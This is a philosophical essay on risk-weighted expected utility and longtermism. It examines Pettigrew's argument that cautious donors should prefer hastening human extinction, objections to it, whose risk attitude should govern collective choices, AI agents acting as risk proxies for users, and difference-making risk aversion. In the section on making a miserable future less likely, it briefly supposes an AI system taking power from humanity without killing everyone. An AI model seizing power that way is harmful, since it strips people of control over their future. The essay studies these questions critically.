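A risk-avoidant person is far more demanding than an expected utility maximiser when the best future is very unlikely, but only somewhat more demanding when it is a serious possibility. Suppose we keep Pettigrew's hundred-to-one odds between the happy and miserable futures but make both more likely. With k = 1.5, prevention is the better option once the probability of the happy future is above 1 in 10,000. With k = 2, that probability must be above 1 in 100.

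### Pettigrew's robustness tests

Pettigrew knows that his probabilities are rough, so he varies them. In place of his own 1 in 100 for extinction, he tries 1 in 50, which users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated when he was writing, and 1 in 6, from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's figure also covers disasters that people survive but humanity never recovers from. Pettigrew finds that the Quiet End Foundation beats the Happy Future Fund at every probability of extinction, for any k of at least 1.5. It also wins whether a donation changes that probability by 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100.

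This is less reassuring than it sounds, because neither number appears in the rule. The rule depends on how likely the best and worst futures are, and it is sensitive to small changes in those probabilities. With k = 1.5, the result reverses if the probability of the happy future doubles to about 1 in 50,000, or if the probability of the miserable future falls from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 25 million.

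In another of his tests, both charities spend part of the money on making the future better if there is one. This roughly doubles the probability of the happy future and divides that of the miserable future by a number n. With k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks higher almost as soon as n starts to rise. With k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher until n is nearly 5, and with k = 2 it still does when n is 9. Pettigrew concedes that the ranking is now very sensitive to the donor's exact degree of caution. He suggests that longtermists might respond by spending more on improving the future and less on ensuring that there is one, though for a donor with k = 2 the shift would have to be dramatic.

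### Two further tests

We constructed the next two tests ourselves to find out how much Pettigrew's result depends on his choice of risk function and how much on his probabilities.

The first keeps his futures but changes the risk function to r(p) = (1 − c)p + cp², a mixture of expected utility (c = 0) and Daniel's function (c = 1). Any c above 0 makes a person risk-avoidant, but an unlikely triumph still gets a weight of at least 1 − c times its probability. With this function, the donor should oppose preventing extinction only if c is about 0.98 or more, which makes the function almost identical to p².

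Compare Pettigrew's donor with someone whose c is 0.59:

| | r(p) = p^1.5 | r(p) = 0.41p + 0.59p² |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an 80% chance of 100 species | 72 | 71 |
| Value of a 50% chance of 100 species | 35 | 35 |
| Value of a 10% chance of 100 species | 3 | 5 |
| Change in REU from the Happy Future Fund | −9 million | +400 million |

The two people would make almost the same choices in Sheila's birdwatching case, yet they disagree completely about extinction. Pettigrew calls his donor's caution moderate because of how she would choose in cases like Sheila's, but those choices don't show how she weighs a chance of 1 in 100,000. Someone with the function we used earlier, 0.9p + 0.1p¹⁰⁰, gives an unlikely disaster nearly eleven times its probability but should still support the Happy Future Fund.

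The second test uses Daniel's function, p², and changes the probabilities. Suppose that the best future has a probability of 0.3, extinction 0.1 and the worst future 0.01, with a middling future taking the rest. Score the best future 1, the worst −1 and the other two 0. The REU is then

0.3² − (1 − 0.99²) = 0.0900 − 0.0199 = 0.0701

If we cut the probability of extinction to 0.09 and raise the others in proportion, the probability of the best future rises to 0.3033 and that of the worst to 0.0101. The REU rises to 0.0920 − 0.0201 = 0.0719. Daniel therefore wants to prevent extinction, although he is more cautious than Pettigrew's donor and thinks the worst future 100,000 times as likely as she does. He would change his mind only if the probability of the worst future rose above about 10%. Someone with a power function would need a k of about 3.8 to oppose preventing extinction, and would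 then value an even chance of 100 species only as much as about 7 for certain.

Both tests assume that a good long future is much more likely than a terrible one. Pettigrew assumed less in his first short statement of the argument, Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021). In that version, the Happy Future Fund raises the probability of a happy future by only twice as much as it raises the probability of a miserable one. He worries that technologies such as gene-editing and advanced AI could produce either. Even safety research might help people misuse them, because researchers have to imagine the misuse to guard against it.

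At odds of two to one, the donor can reach his conclusion without neglecting the best future. If both long futures are unlikely, c only has to exceed a third. With the risk function p^1.5, the conclusion follows whenever the happy future has a probability below about 20%. So a longtermist who answers Pettigrew by pointing to the shape of his risk function also has to defend her optimism about how a long future would go.

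### Changing what counts as good

Someone might instead accept REU and reject the assumption that only human pleasure and pain matter. Pettigrew considers several alternatives, including one on which animals and conscious machines also count. A long happy future then contains more pleasure, but a long miserable one contains more suffering, and multiplying every utility by the same number doesn't change the ranking. He adds that the history of livestock is less encouraging than that of humans, since the number of farmed animals has grown enormously while their average well-being has plummeted.

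Art, science and philosophy might have value beyond the pleasure they give. This would add to the happy future without making the miserable one any worse, so it could rescue the case for prevention. According to Pettigrew, with k = 1.5 these goods would have to multiply the value of the happy future by more than 2.5, and with k = 1.6 by about 8.5. (Recalculating from his figures gives slightly higher limits, about 2.9 and 9.)

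The existence of human beings, or of any creatures that can reason morally, might also be good in itself, which would raise the value of both long futures. Pettigrew answers that we value such creatures for what they could do, such as make art or care for one another. In the miserable future they never do these things, so their existence adds no value, and if human cruelty causes the misery, their existence may make that future even worse. He gives a similar answer to people who say that nearly everyone wants humanity to continue. He thinks people want it to continue in a way that is good on the whole, and the miserable future would thwart that wish.

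These answers concern the miserable future, but the argument is more vulnerable to objections about the middling one. The middling future has a 99% probability, and Pettigrew gives it a value of 10¹¹, equal to ten years of extraordinary pleasure for a population of 10 billion. The Quiet End Foundation reduces the probability of the middling future by about ten million times as much as it reduces that of the miserable one. The foundation is therefore the better choice only if losing the middling future is less than about a ten-millionth as bad as the long misery. If we set the value of the middling future at 10¹², equal to a century of such pleasure, the donor should support the Happy Future Fund with either k = 1.5 or k = 1.6. With k = 2, the donor should do so if the value is slightly higher than that.

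A catch-all future could easily be worth that much, because the category includes some futures in which humanity survives for the full billion years. Anyone who thinks an ordinary human life has much value will find ten good years a very low estimate for those futures. Even if human existence adds no value to a world of torment, the conclusion would be reversed if it added a small amount in ordinary futures.

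### Whether the conclusion discredits the theory

Critics of REU can treat the argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*, concluding that REU is wrong because it leads to an absurd conclusion. Most people, including most cautious people, would surely say no if asked whether we should end humanity to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future when a wonderful one is a hundred times as likely. Much of REU's appeal comes from its fit with cautious choices such as the ones Allais described, so a case that it fits badly should count against it.

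Defenders can answer that expected utility theory does no better with numbers this large. With Pettigrew's utilities, a donor who maximises expected utility should let a million people die if she could instead raise the probability of the happy future by one in ten billion. That increase is worth a billion years of life, more years than a million people could live in total. Expected value theory may also face a more basic difficulty. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson discusses an argument that, if we judge outcomes by their total value and count distant lives as much as present ones, we can never use expected value theory to compare our options morally. One way to avoid this absurdity is to adopt a risk-sensitive theory, and REU is a candidate.

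So odd advice about the distant future isn't by itself a reason to favor expected utility. It does count more against REU if the main reason to believe REU is that it matches our intuitions, whereas many people accept expected utility because they find the sure-thing principle compelling. But Buchak also argues that utilities and probabilities don't determine a person's attitude to risk, and Pettigrew's case doesn't affect that argument.

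A defender of REU can also keep the theory and reject p^1.5 as a description of sensible caution. But Buchak's theory sets few limits on the risk function, so it still counts Pettigrew's donor as rational. Someone who thinks that no rational person could make her choice, given those probabilities and utilities, has to reject the theory or add limits to it. Weighted-linear utility, the alternative that gives each outcome its own weight, permits the same choice but makes its source plainer, because the donor would have to give the miserable future about a hundred times the weight of the happy one.

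Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, describe another strange consequence of the theory. Suppose there are two planets, ours and one nearby. There is a 30% chance that civilisation becomes a dystopia wherever it exists and a 70% chance that it becomes a utopia. A utopia has a utility of 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², civilisation on a single planet is worth −100 + (0.7² × 200) = −2, slightly less than an empty planet. Humanity can go extinct now, or wait and find out whether it can reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there as well. It has a 50% chance of succeeding, and if it does, it will then go extinct here too.

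| Plan | Dystopia on the other planet | Both planets empty | Utopia on the other planet | REU, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go extinct now | 30% | 0% | 70% | −2 |
| Wait, then go extinct | 15% | 50% | 35% | −15.5 |

Waiting gives an even chance of replacing a gamble worth −2 with an outcome worth 0, yet REU ranks it far below going extinct at once. Adding a middle outcome cuts the weight on utopia from 0.49 to about 0.12, but the weight on dystopia only from 0.51 to about 0.28. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a good enough reason to abandon the theory. Williamson and Bottomley identified the same fault when they objected that REU violates Betweenness. Under weighted-linear utility, waiting could not be worse than going extinct now.

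Another defence of longtermism is that the donor should not judge her gamble in isolation. Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, argues that a planner should favour some policies that look too risky on their own once she considers the other risks her society will face. This may well be right for many public policies, but it helps less here, because it is hard to see what gains could make up for a billion years of misery.

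Pettigrew doesn't say which assumption we should give up. In the version he published in *The Monist* in 2024, he uses the same four futures and reaches the same result as in his 2022 draft, but he claims less. He ended the draft's main argument by saying he hoped to have made it plausible that longtermists should try to bring about extinction. In the published version, he says only that longtermists' most popular argument implies this. He adds that the conclusion seems wrong to him, though he can't find the mistake, and that he may have produced a *reductio* of the consequentialist approach behind that argument.

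He changed the example of Sheila as well. In the published version she is a donor choosing between 49 extra happy lives for certain and an even chance of 100. All these people will live after her death, so she can't be choosing the safe option to spare herself regret. (Both versions also argue that even a donor who isn't cautious should respect the caution of the people her choice affects, a claim that *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* disputes.)

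### Making a miserable future less likely

Even if the donor accepts everything in the model, she has more than two charities to choose from. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that she could work directly against possible causes of a miserable long future, such as permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. Whatever her attitude to risk, she should prefer moving probability from the miserable future to a better long one over moving the same amount to extinction.

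On Pettigrew's numbers, the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by about 10⁻¹² and raises the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁵. With k = 1.5, this gains 8.9 million units of REU. Moving the same 10⁻¹² to the middling future would gain 15.2 million without raising the probability of extinction. To match the foundation, direct work would only have to remove one part in 100,000 of the existing risk of misery.

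An attempt to end humanity could also make misery more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that extinction could come about voluntarily, and note that even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement expects to fail, because success would require everyone to comply. Any other route would probably involve disasters that people might survive, such as a war or an AI system that takes power from humanity without killing everyone, and the survivors would live in a worse world than before. With Pettigrew's numbers, the foundation loses its advantage if its work raises the probability of the miserable future by even a ten-millionth as much as it raises the probability of extinction.

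Pettigrew considers donations that improve the future, but he argues that if the Happy Future Fund can spend part of its money this way, so can the Quiet End Foundation. That is a fair way to compare the two charities, but it doesn't explain why the donor should give any money to hastening extinction when she could spend all of it on making a long future better.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge that their reply about direct work doesn't rule out that earlier extinction would be better than later extinction if those were the only options. Their reply offers the donor a better option than the Quiet End Foundation, but it doesn't restore the case for the Happy Future Fund, which still makes the miserable future more likely. A cautious longtermist who wants to spend money on preventing extinction has to show that good futures are likely or valuable enough to justify that added risk.

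## Whose attitude to risk should decide

When people choose only for themselves, Buchak's theory lets each follow their own attitude to risk. But Ruth and Daniel are choosing for everyone. The committee has to use some risk function, and even if its members agree on the probabilities and utilities, they can't work out from those alone which one to use.

The committee could use the chooser's own attitude to risk. Pettigrew considers a view on which morality determines how good each outcome is and the chooser supplies the risk function. Ruth would then be right to proceed and Daniel right to hold back, so everyone else's fate would depend on which of them had the deciding vote. The committee could instead use the attitudes of the people its choice affects. Or morality might require the same attitude in all such choices, as utilitarians assume when they tell everyone to maximise expected utility.

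### The Risk Principle

Under Buchak's Risk Principle, someone choosing on behalf of one other person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it. If they don't, they should choose as though the person had the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen retells Buchak's main example in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. You might try heat on yourself, but she thinks you should give him ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

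Buchak (2019) argues in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that when we choose for someone else, we should presume that he wouldn't take a risk unless all reasonable people would. Her reason is that we should be able to justify a risk to the person we impose it on. She treats tastes differently. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy chocolate for someone whose taste you don't know. But you shouldn't take a risk for him if a sizable minority would refuse it, even if most people would take it.

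"Reasonable" is narrower than "rational" here. Suppose someone values success as a musician at 10, success as a lawyer at 1, and failure at either at 0. If she has a 98% chance of succeeding as a musician, Buchak thinks choosing law would be unreasonable, even if her preferences are consistent. Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, which means r(½) = 1/6, is close to the limit of reasonable caution. Daniel's r(½) is 1/4, so he cares three times as much about the worse half and is within the limit.

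This limit would decide the committee's vote. Between any two of its points, a convex curve never rises above the straight line joining them, so if r is 1/6 at one half and 1 at certainty, r(0.9) can be at most 0.833. Proceeding is then worth at most 83.3, less than the 85 for holding back. If the Risk Principle extends to groups and nobody knows the public's attitudes, even Ruth should vote to hold back.

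Buchak applies the principle to climate policy. She assumes that policymakers answer to future people as well as present ones, at least for the next 200 years or so. We don't know how cautious those people will be, so she concludes that choices whose largest effects fall on them should be very risk-avoidant.

### Eight climbers on one rope

Pettigrew accepts part of this. He imagines eight climbers roped together on a mountain. The leader has reached a stretch where a fall would drag everyone down and injure them very badly, and she has to decide whether to go on without consulting the others. They all agree on the chances and on how much they value the summit, a safe descent and avoiding injury. She knows from years of climbing with them that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

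Pettigrew thinks the case shows that cautious people's attitudes deserve extra weight, but he doesn't give them a veto. Buchak's principle would forbid you to take a risk for your acquaintance even if there were only a one in a million chance that he would refuse it, and Pettigrew thinks that is too strong. He also thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are cautious enough to oppose them.

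Under his revised principle, the chooser should combine the risk functions of the people affected, for example by taking a weighted average in which more cautious people count for more. If she is unsure of their attitudes, she should follow her evidence but lean towards the cautious possibilities. The principle applies only where someone might come to harm, so you may book a holiday in Bucharest that will be either good or wonderful for a cautious friend who would prefer one in Budapest that is sure to be very good.

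Pettigrew leaves the weights open, and the result can depend on them. Suppose, for illustration, that the summit is worth 100 and serious injury 0, with an 80% chance of reaching the summit. The five bolder climbers maximise expected utility and value going on at 80. The other three have Daniel's risk function and value it at 64. A simple average gives 74. If descending is worth 75, the leader should turn back even though everyone counts equally and most of them want to go on. If descending is worth 70, she should turn back only if each cautious climber counts nearly three times as much as each bold one. So someone can agree with Pettigrew about the climbers without giving cautious people extra weight.

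Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a more natural explanation is that the leader should avoid imposing a significant risk of harm on people who haven't consented to it. This also fits cases that they think are awkward for Pettigrew. A doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who agrees to it, without first finding out how cautious he is. You may also give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since the gift can't hurt them. To allow the raffle ticket, Pettigrew has to limit his principle to harmful choices, a limit already built into the consent explanation.

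They add that extra weight for caution seems arbitrary, because people could complain that we were too timid or too bold on their behalf. A more even-handed chooser might average all the reasonable attitudes to risk, or rank one option above another only when it ranks higher under every reasonable attitude.

### When everyone prefers the other option

Using other people's risk function doesn't guarantee that we choose what they would want. Pettigrew gives an example with a fair coin and two people, Ann and Bob. Ann maximises expected utility, while Bob is slightly cautious, with r(p) = p^1.4.

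| | Heads | Tails | Worth to Ann | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 12, Bob 0 (total 12) | Ann −8, Bob 0 (total −8) | 2 | 0 |
| Option B | Ann 1, Bob 12 (total 13) | Ann 1, Bob −8 (total −7) | 1 | −0.42 |

Ann and Bob both prefer option A. But option B produces one more unit in total however the coin lands, so anyone who wants the greatest total welfare should choose B.

Pettigrew replies that this problem isn't specific to REU, since someone who maximised expected total utility would also choose B. He blames the conflict on the difference between Ann's and Bob's attitudes. He credits the philosopher Simon Blessenohl with showing that such a conflict needs only two people who rank a pair of options in opposite orders, which could also happen because they disagree about probabilities.

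But the conflict can arise even between people who share the same probabilities and attitude to risk. In Mogensen's simplest case, two people can have 5 units of utility each, or flip a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both have the risk function p², so each values the flip at 2.75 and prefers the 5, even though the flip guarantees a total of 11 instead of 10. If they both maximised expected utility, each would value the flip at 5.5 and prefer it. REU therefore makes the problem worse, because people who maximise expected utility and share the same probabilities can never unanimously oppose the option with the higher expected total, since their expected utilities add up to that total.

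Someone might dislike the coin flip because it leaves the two people unequal. The published version of Mogensen's paper blocks this reply with the Allais prizes:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $5 million | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 |
| Second option | Afryea $1 million, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5 million, Beom-seok $1 million | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1 million |

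If both have the usual Allais preferences, both prefer the first option, in which Afryea gets the sure million and Beom-seok gets the 10% chance of $5 million. Yet on every ticket the two options give out the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which. A consequentialist, who thinks only the value of outcomes matters, should therefore be indifferent between them.

A chooser can add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply a risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does. Or she can calculate each person's REU and add those up, which favours the first option. Mogensen argues that respect for people's risk attitudes supports adding up each person's REU, and that a consequentialist can't do this.

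Pettigrew (2023), in *Utilitarianism and risk*, answers that what we owe people is mainly a justification for the risk function we use, rather than for the choice itself. He compares this to choosing for two people who have the same evidence but reasonably disagree about whether the stock market will rise. Utilitarianism doesn't settle whose probabilities to use, so we might look for probabilities that we can justify to both. If they then complain that we chose against their wishes, we can reply that we were considering total welfare, while they were considering their own.

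Mogensen finds this unpersuasive. In the Allais example, the second option maximises total welfare whatever risk function we use, so telling Afryea and Beom-seok that we used theirs shows no particular respect for them. That seems right. If we consult people about risk out of a concern for justification, it is hard to see why that concern should not also apply to the choice itself, which they both object to.

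Kowalczyk and Venkatesh draw a different lesson from a similar case. If people's preferences about risk reflect their interests, then a policy they all prefer should be better, even when it only changes who gets which prize. They think the most promising response is to deny that these preferences reflect people's interests. But then we have little reason to defer to the preferences, unless we are acting as someone's elected representative or legal proxy.

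Buchak's work on distributive justice faces a related objection. She imagines an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society, and she gives this observer the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. With r(p) = p², the observer would rather have two people get 2 each than have one get 4 and the other nothing, which is worth only 1 from behind this "veil of ignorance". Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that when outcomes are uncertain, this method can go against unanimous preferences and even guarantee a worse distribution. An illustration shows how, if the observer treats the coin and her own identity as one big lottery:

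| | Heads | Tails | REU behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 1.5 each | 10.1 each | 3.65 |
| Second policy | One gets 0, the other 4 | 10 each | 3.75 |

By the observer's own standard, the first policy gives the better distribution whether the coin lands heads (1.5 against 1) or tails (10.1 against 10), yet she chooses the second. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, disputes an earlier step, the assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

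These conflicts arise because one person gains where another loses, so they matter less for extinction, which would kill everyone, than for most policies. If all the people affected rank the possible outcomes in the same order and share a risk function, adding up their individual REUs gives the same answer as taking the REU of the total. Lasting tyranny is different because the rulers may do best in the outcome that is worst for everyone else.

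### People who may never exist

This reconciliation works for people alive now but doesn't extend to future people, because the choice may determine whether they exist. Mogensen argues that a person has no level of welfare in an outcome where she never exists, so she has no REU for a gamble that includes that outcome. The total of everyone's REUs is then undefined too.

He considers three solutions. We could count only the people who are certain to exist, but then respect for risk attitudes would have almost no bearing on the long-run future. We could say that people who never exist have a welfare of zero, which he finds incredible. Or we could calculate each person's REU on the assumption that a particular population exists, add these up to get that population's value, and then take the REU across the possible populations.

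The last method can count an extra happy person against an option. Suppose that three states are equally likely and everyone has the risk function p²:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra life | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10 | 6.67 |
| With the extra life | Afryea 4, Csaba 0 | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 0, Csaba 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 10, Csaba 1 | 4.56 |

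Csaba gets a life worth living in state 3, and nothing else changes. But states 2 and 3 now contain the same three people, so the method treats them as a single event. Within that event, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10, which counts as only 2.5. This is the grouping mistake that Thoma and Weisberg identified. It leads Mogensen to conclude that he knows of no principle that both respects people's attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when the population can vary.

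Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find a further difficulty in the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect which people come to exist. These choices can also affect how cautious those people are. Suppose a woman could have a child in her twenties, when her life is turbulent. That child would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. If she waited until her thirties, she would have a different child, who would be sure of a satisfactory life but would grow up bold. Whichever child she has, she should have had the other by that child's standards, because the cautious child would favour the sure outcome and the bold child would favour the gamble.

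We might avoid this by using the attitude to risk of whoever would exist under each option, but this can favour an option whose outcomes are worse whether things go well or badly. Suppose that a child's life will be an even gamble between 105 and 5 in the suburbs, where the child would grow up cautious, or between 100 and 0 in the city, where the child would grow up bold. With r(p) = p² for the cautious child and r(p) = √p for the bold one, the suburbs are worth 30 and the city about 71. On this approach the parents should choose the city, although the suburban child would do better by 5 in either case.

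Pettigrew grants that the general question is difficult. He claims only that if we would refuse a risk on behalf of each possible population, we should refuse it when we don't know which of them will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population will be cautious enough for this to apply. They add that the same puzzles return if some populations are more cautious than others.

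Those problems weaken the argument that a bold donor must adopt the caution of people in the distant future. They don't arise for the billions of people already alive, who exist whatever the committee decides and could tell it how much risk they would accept.

### Choosing for a public that has not been asked

The committee's decision could depend on how common each attitude to risk is among the public. Suppose everyone is like either Ruth or Daniel. If the committee averages their risk functions equally, it should hold back when more than about 56% of people are like Daniel. If each cautious person, like Daniel, counts twice, 38% is enough. If Buchak's view about sizable minorities applies here, a smaller share might be enough.

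These proportions are hard to measure. A pollster might ask, "What is the highest chance of human extinction you would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI?" With the committee's utilities, Ruth would answer 15% and Daniel about 7.8%. But someone who maximised expected utility and scored a future without the system at 92.2 instead of 85 would also answer 7.8%. The answer depends on both how much people value the benefits and how cautious they are, so it can't separate the two, just as one choice couldn't distinguish Alice from Bob. Asking people how likely they think extinction is, as the AI Impacts survey asked researchers, doesn't measure their caution or how much they value the benefits.

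The answers would also depend on wording. "The benefits of advanced AI" could mean cheaper software or a cure for cancer, and someone might accept a much higher risk over a century than over ten years. Nobody has practice at weighing extinction against benefits, and even in experiments on gambling, people's apparent attitudes to risk change with how researchers ask.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh make an exception for elected representatives, so a government might have to defer to its citizens' attitudes to risk even if a company's directors need not. But the company could still face their objection about consent. If it is wrong to impose a significant risk of serious harm on people who haven't agreed to it, showing that most people are as bold as Ruth wouldn't be enough, because the others still haven't agreed. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim that such a duty exists, and a strict version of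 it would rule out nuclear power and much else.

### AI agents acting for users

A smaller version of the problem arises whenever an AI agent, a system that can carry out complex tasks with little supervision, makes decisions for a user. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. They have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain to get one at the other. Nate tries for the fashionable restaurant, while Kate chooses the mediocre one. An assistant with information only about their tastes and the odds would have no basis for booking them different restaurants.

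Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design such an agent. A proxy copies its user's attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that its developer sets or tightly limits to get good results. They compare agents with human professionals. A personal assistant mostly works as the client asks, while a lawyer also has to follow the profession's rules.

The difference could be large even between gambles with the same expected utility. For example, they compare a coin flip between winning 10 and losing 1 with a coin flip between winning 1,000,010 and losing 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so a tool that maximised expected utility would rank them equally. Daniel's proxy would value the small bet at 1.75 and the large one at about −500,000.

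If an agent doesn't know its user's attitude to risk, the Risk Principle would make it as cautious as the most cautious reasonable person. Pettigrew's version would let it use evidence about the user and take more risk when nobody could get hurt, such as when booking a restaurant. Unlike the lead climber, an agent can often ask its user, although Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's hypothetical choices don't predict their actual ones.

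The case for a proxy is strongest when only the user bears the risk. A reckless user's proxy could endanger other people, who never chose his attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry about "responsibility gaps", where an agent does harm and nobody can be held accountable. They argue that developers have moral duties to society as well as to users, which is a reason to limit how much risk a proxy can take.

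An assistant acting as Kate's faithful proxy may still need to choose differently than she would on a single evening. Like Samuelson's colleague, Kate might refuse one gamble but accept a hundred, so an assistant that plans all her dinners together might take the gamble each time. It should stay cautious about a single decision that could cost her all her savings.

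## Risk to the world and risk of making no difference

Unlike a committee with the power to stop an AI system, a donor can't be sure that her choice will make a difference. Greaves and colleagues imagine Evie, who has $1,000 to give and believes that preventing human extinction does the most good on average. But the chance that her $1,000 decides whether humanity survives may be one in a trillion trillion. If she buys mosquito nets instead, she will probably help somebody. Many people in her position choose the nets and say they are risk-averse.

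The risk they have in mind is giving up $1,000 for nothing. Mustafa, another donor in the same paper, worries about this too. He thinks that each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. He splits his money between them, even though one does slightly more good on average, because this lowers his chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%. Greaves and colleagues call both donors' attitude difference-making risk aversion. It does not protect the world, since Evie's nets don't change the risk of extinction.

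### One gift, two rankings

Suppose that a catastrophe has a utility of 0, a good future has a utility of 100, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. A wealthy donor can either lower the risk to 4% or pay for a benefit that adds 0.8 units of utility whether or not the catastrophe occurs. She has Daniel's risk function, r(p) = p².

If she applies it to how the world goes, the status quo is worth 0.95² × 100 = 90.25. The safety gift raises this to 0.96² × 100 = 92.16 by cutting the risk, and the other gift raises it to 91.05 by adding a certain benefit of 0.8. If she applies it to the difference she makes, the safety gift is worth 0.01² × 100 = 0.01, because it has a 1% chance of adding 100 and otherwise adds nothing, while the other gift is worth 0.8.

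| | Gain in EU | Gain in REU, r applied to the world | REU of the difference she makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk from 5% to 4% | 1.00 | 1.91 | 0.01 |
| Certain benefit | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The ranking of the options reverses because the ticket that the safety gift changes gets a different weight. Of the 100 lottery tickets that represent the future, five bring catastrophe, and the gift prevents it on one of them, ticket 5. If the tickets are ordered by how well the world goes, ticket 5 gets a weight of 0.0191. If they are ordered by how much the donor achieves, it becomes the best ticket, because it is the only one on which she achieves anything, and its weight falls to 0.0001. An expected utility maximiser ranks the options the same either way, since subtracting what would have happened anyway lowers the value of both by the same amount.

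The gap between the two valuations widens as the gift gets smaller. A gift that cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in a million is worth about 1.9 times its expected value to someone who is risk-averse about what happens to the world, but only a millionth of its expected value to someone who is risk-averse about the difference she makes.

A project that might backfire is even less attractive to the donor. Suppose it would prevent a catastrophe on two of the 100 tickets and cause one on another. The total risk still falls to 4%, so the gain for the world is still 1.91. But the donor now has a 1% chance of doing enormous harm, and the REU of her difference is −100 + (0.99² × 100) + (0.02² × 100) = −1.95, so she would rather do nothing.

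Evie might instead say that she ignores tiny probabilities. Greaves and colleagues point out that this also works only if she is thinking about the difference she herself makes, because her chance of preventing extinction is tiny but the chance of extinction may not be.

### The conflict with benevolence

Greaves and colleagues call a person purely benevolent if they prefer one option to another exactly when it is better. They argue that difference-making risk aversion is in deep tension with benevolence, and they begin with an example involving a coin flip. The table shows how good the world is under each option, with numbers chosen to fit their example.

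| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 25 |

Option A improves matters by 10 however the coin lands, while Option B improves them by either 0 or 25, depending on the coin. A donor who applies r(p) = p² to the difference she makes values A at 10 and B at 6.25, so she chooses A.

Yet B is the better prospect for the world. Both options guarantee at least 10 and give an even chance of at least 20, but only B offers any chance of 25. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning that B gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher probability of reaching some level. REU ranks a stochastically dominant option higher when r is strictly increasing and REU is applied to total outcomes. Here it values A at 12.5 and B at 13.75.

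The donor's only objection to B is that if the coin lands heads, the world reaches 10 without her help. That objection is about her own role, and it's hard to see why someone who cared only about the world would give up anything to change that role.

### When everyone plays safe

The attitude can also lead a group whose members share a goal to a worse outcome. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe and a risky way of saving lives. The safe one saves two people but does a small harm, say equivalent to half a life. The risky one has an equal chance of saving four people or nobody, and exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed.

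With r(p) = p², each man values his risky project at 1 life and his safe one at 1.5. Both therefore choose their safe projects, and together they do good worth 3 lives. If both had chosen their risky projects, they would have saved 4 lives for certain.

Rio and Renzo could avoid this by caring about the difference they make together. But stopping at two people would be odd, and if they include everyone whose actions matter, they end up caring about how the world goes.

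Benevolent people can also fail to get the best result for other reasons, such as being unable to communicate or having different beliefs. Greaves and colleagues argue that Rio and Renzo fail only because of their preferences. They prove that the same failure can't happen to people who share probabilities and utilities and all maximise expected utility, because nobody has a reason to depart from the best combination of choices.

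That proof doesn't protect people who are risk-avoidant about the world, as another of their examples shows. We can put Daniel and Ruth in it, with illustrative numbers for the lives saved if a coin lands heads or tails:

| | Ruth chooses A | Ruth chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel chooses A | 50 or 150 | 5 or 205 |
| Daniel chooses B | 90 | 45 or 145 |

Ruth and Daniel each prefer B whatever the other does, so they save 45 or 145 people when they could have saved 50 or 150. Greaves and colleagues offer two interpretations. Benevolence may require one particular attitude to risk, which would count against Buchak's view that several are permissible. Or the problem may come from a failure to agree on an attitude to risk, much like a failure to agree on the facts. On either interpretation, the coin-flip argument is more secure than this one because it needs only one person.

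Ambiguity aversion about the difference one makes leads to a similar collective failure. Two people who each avoid betting on an urn of unknown composition can pass up two bets that together would certainly have saved more lives. Greaves and colleagues don't find the same conflict with stochastic dominance for ambiguity aversion.

### The appeal to a meaningful life

The best defence Greaves and colleagues find for the attitude is that people want their lives to mean something. A donor who saves hundreds of children from malaria has done something significant. If she instead funds work to prevent extinction and it changes nothing, she has made the same sacrifice without achieving anything significant.

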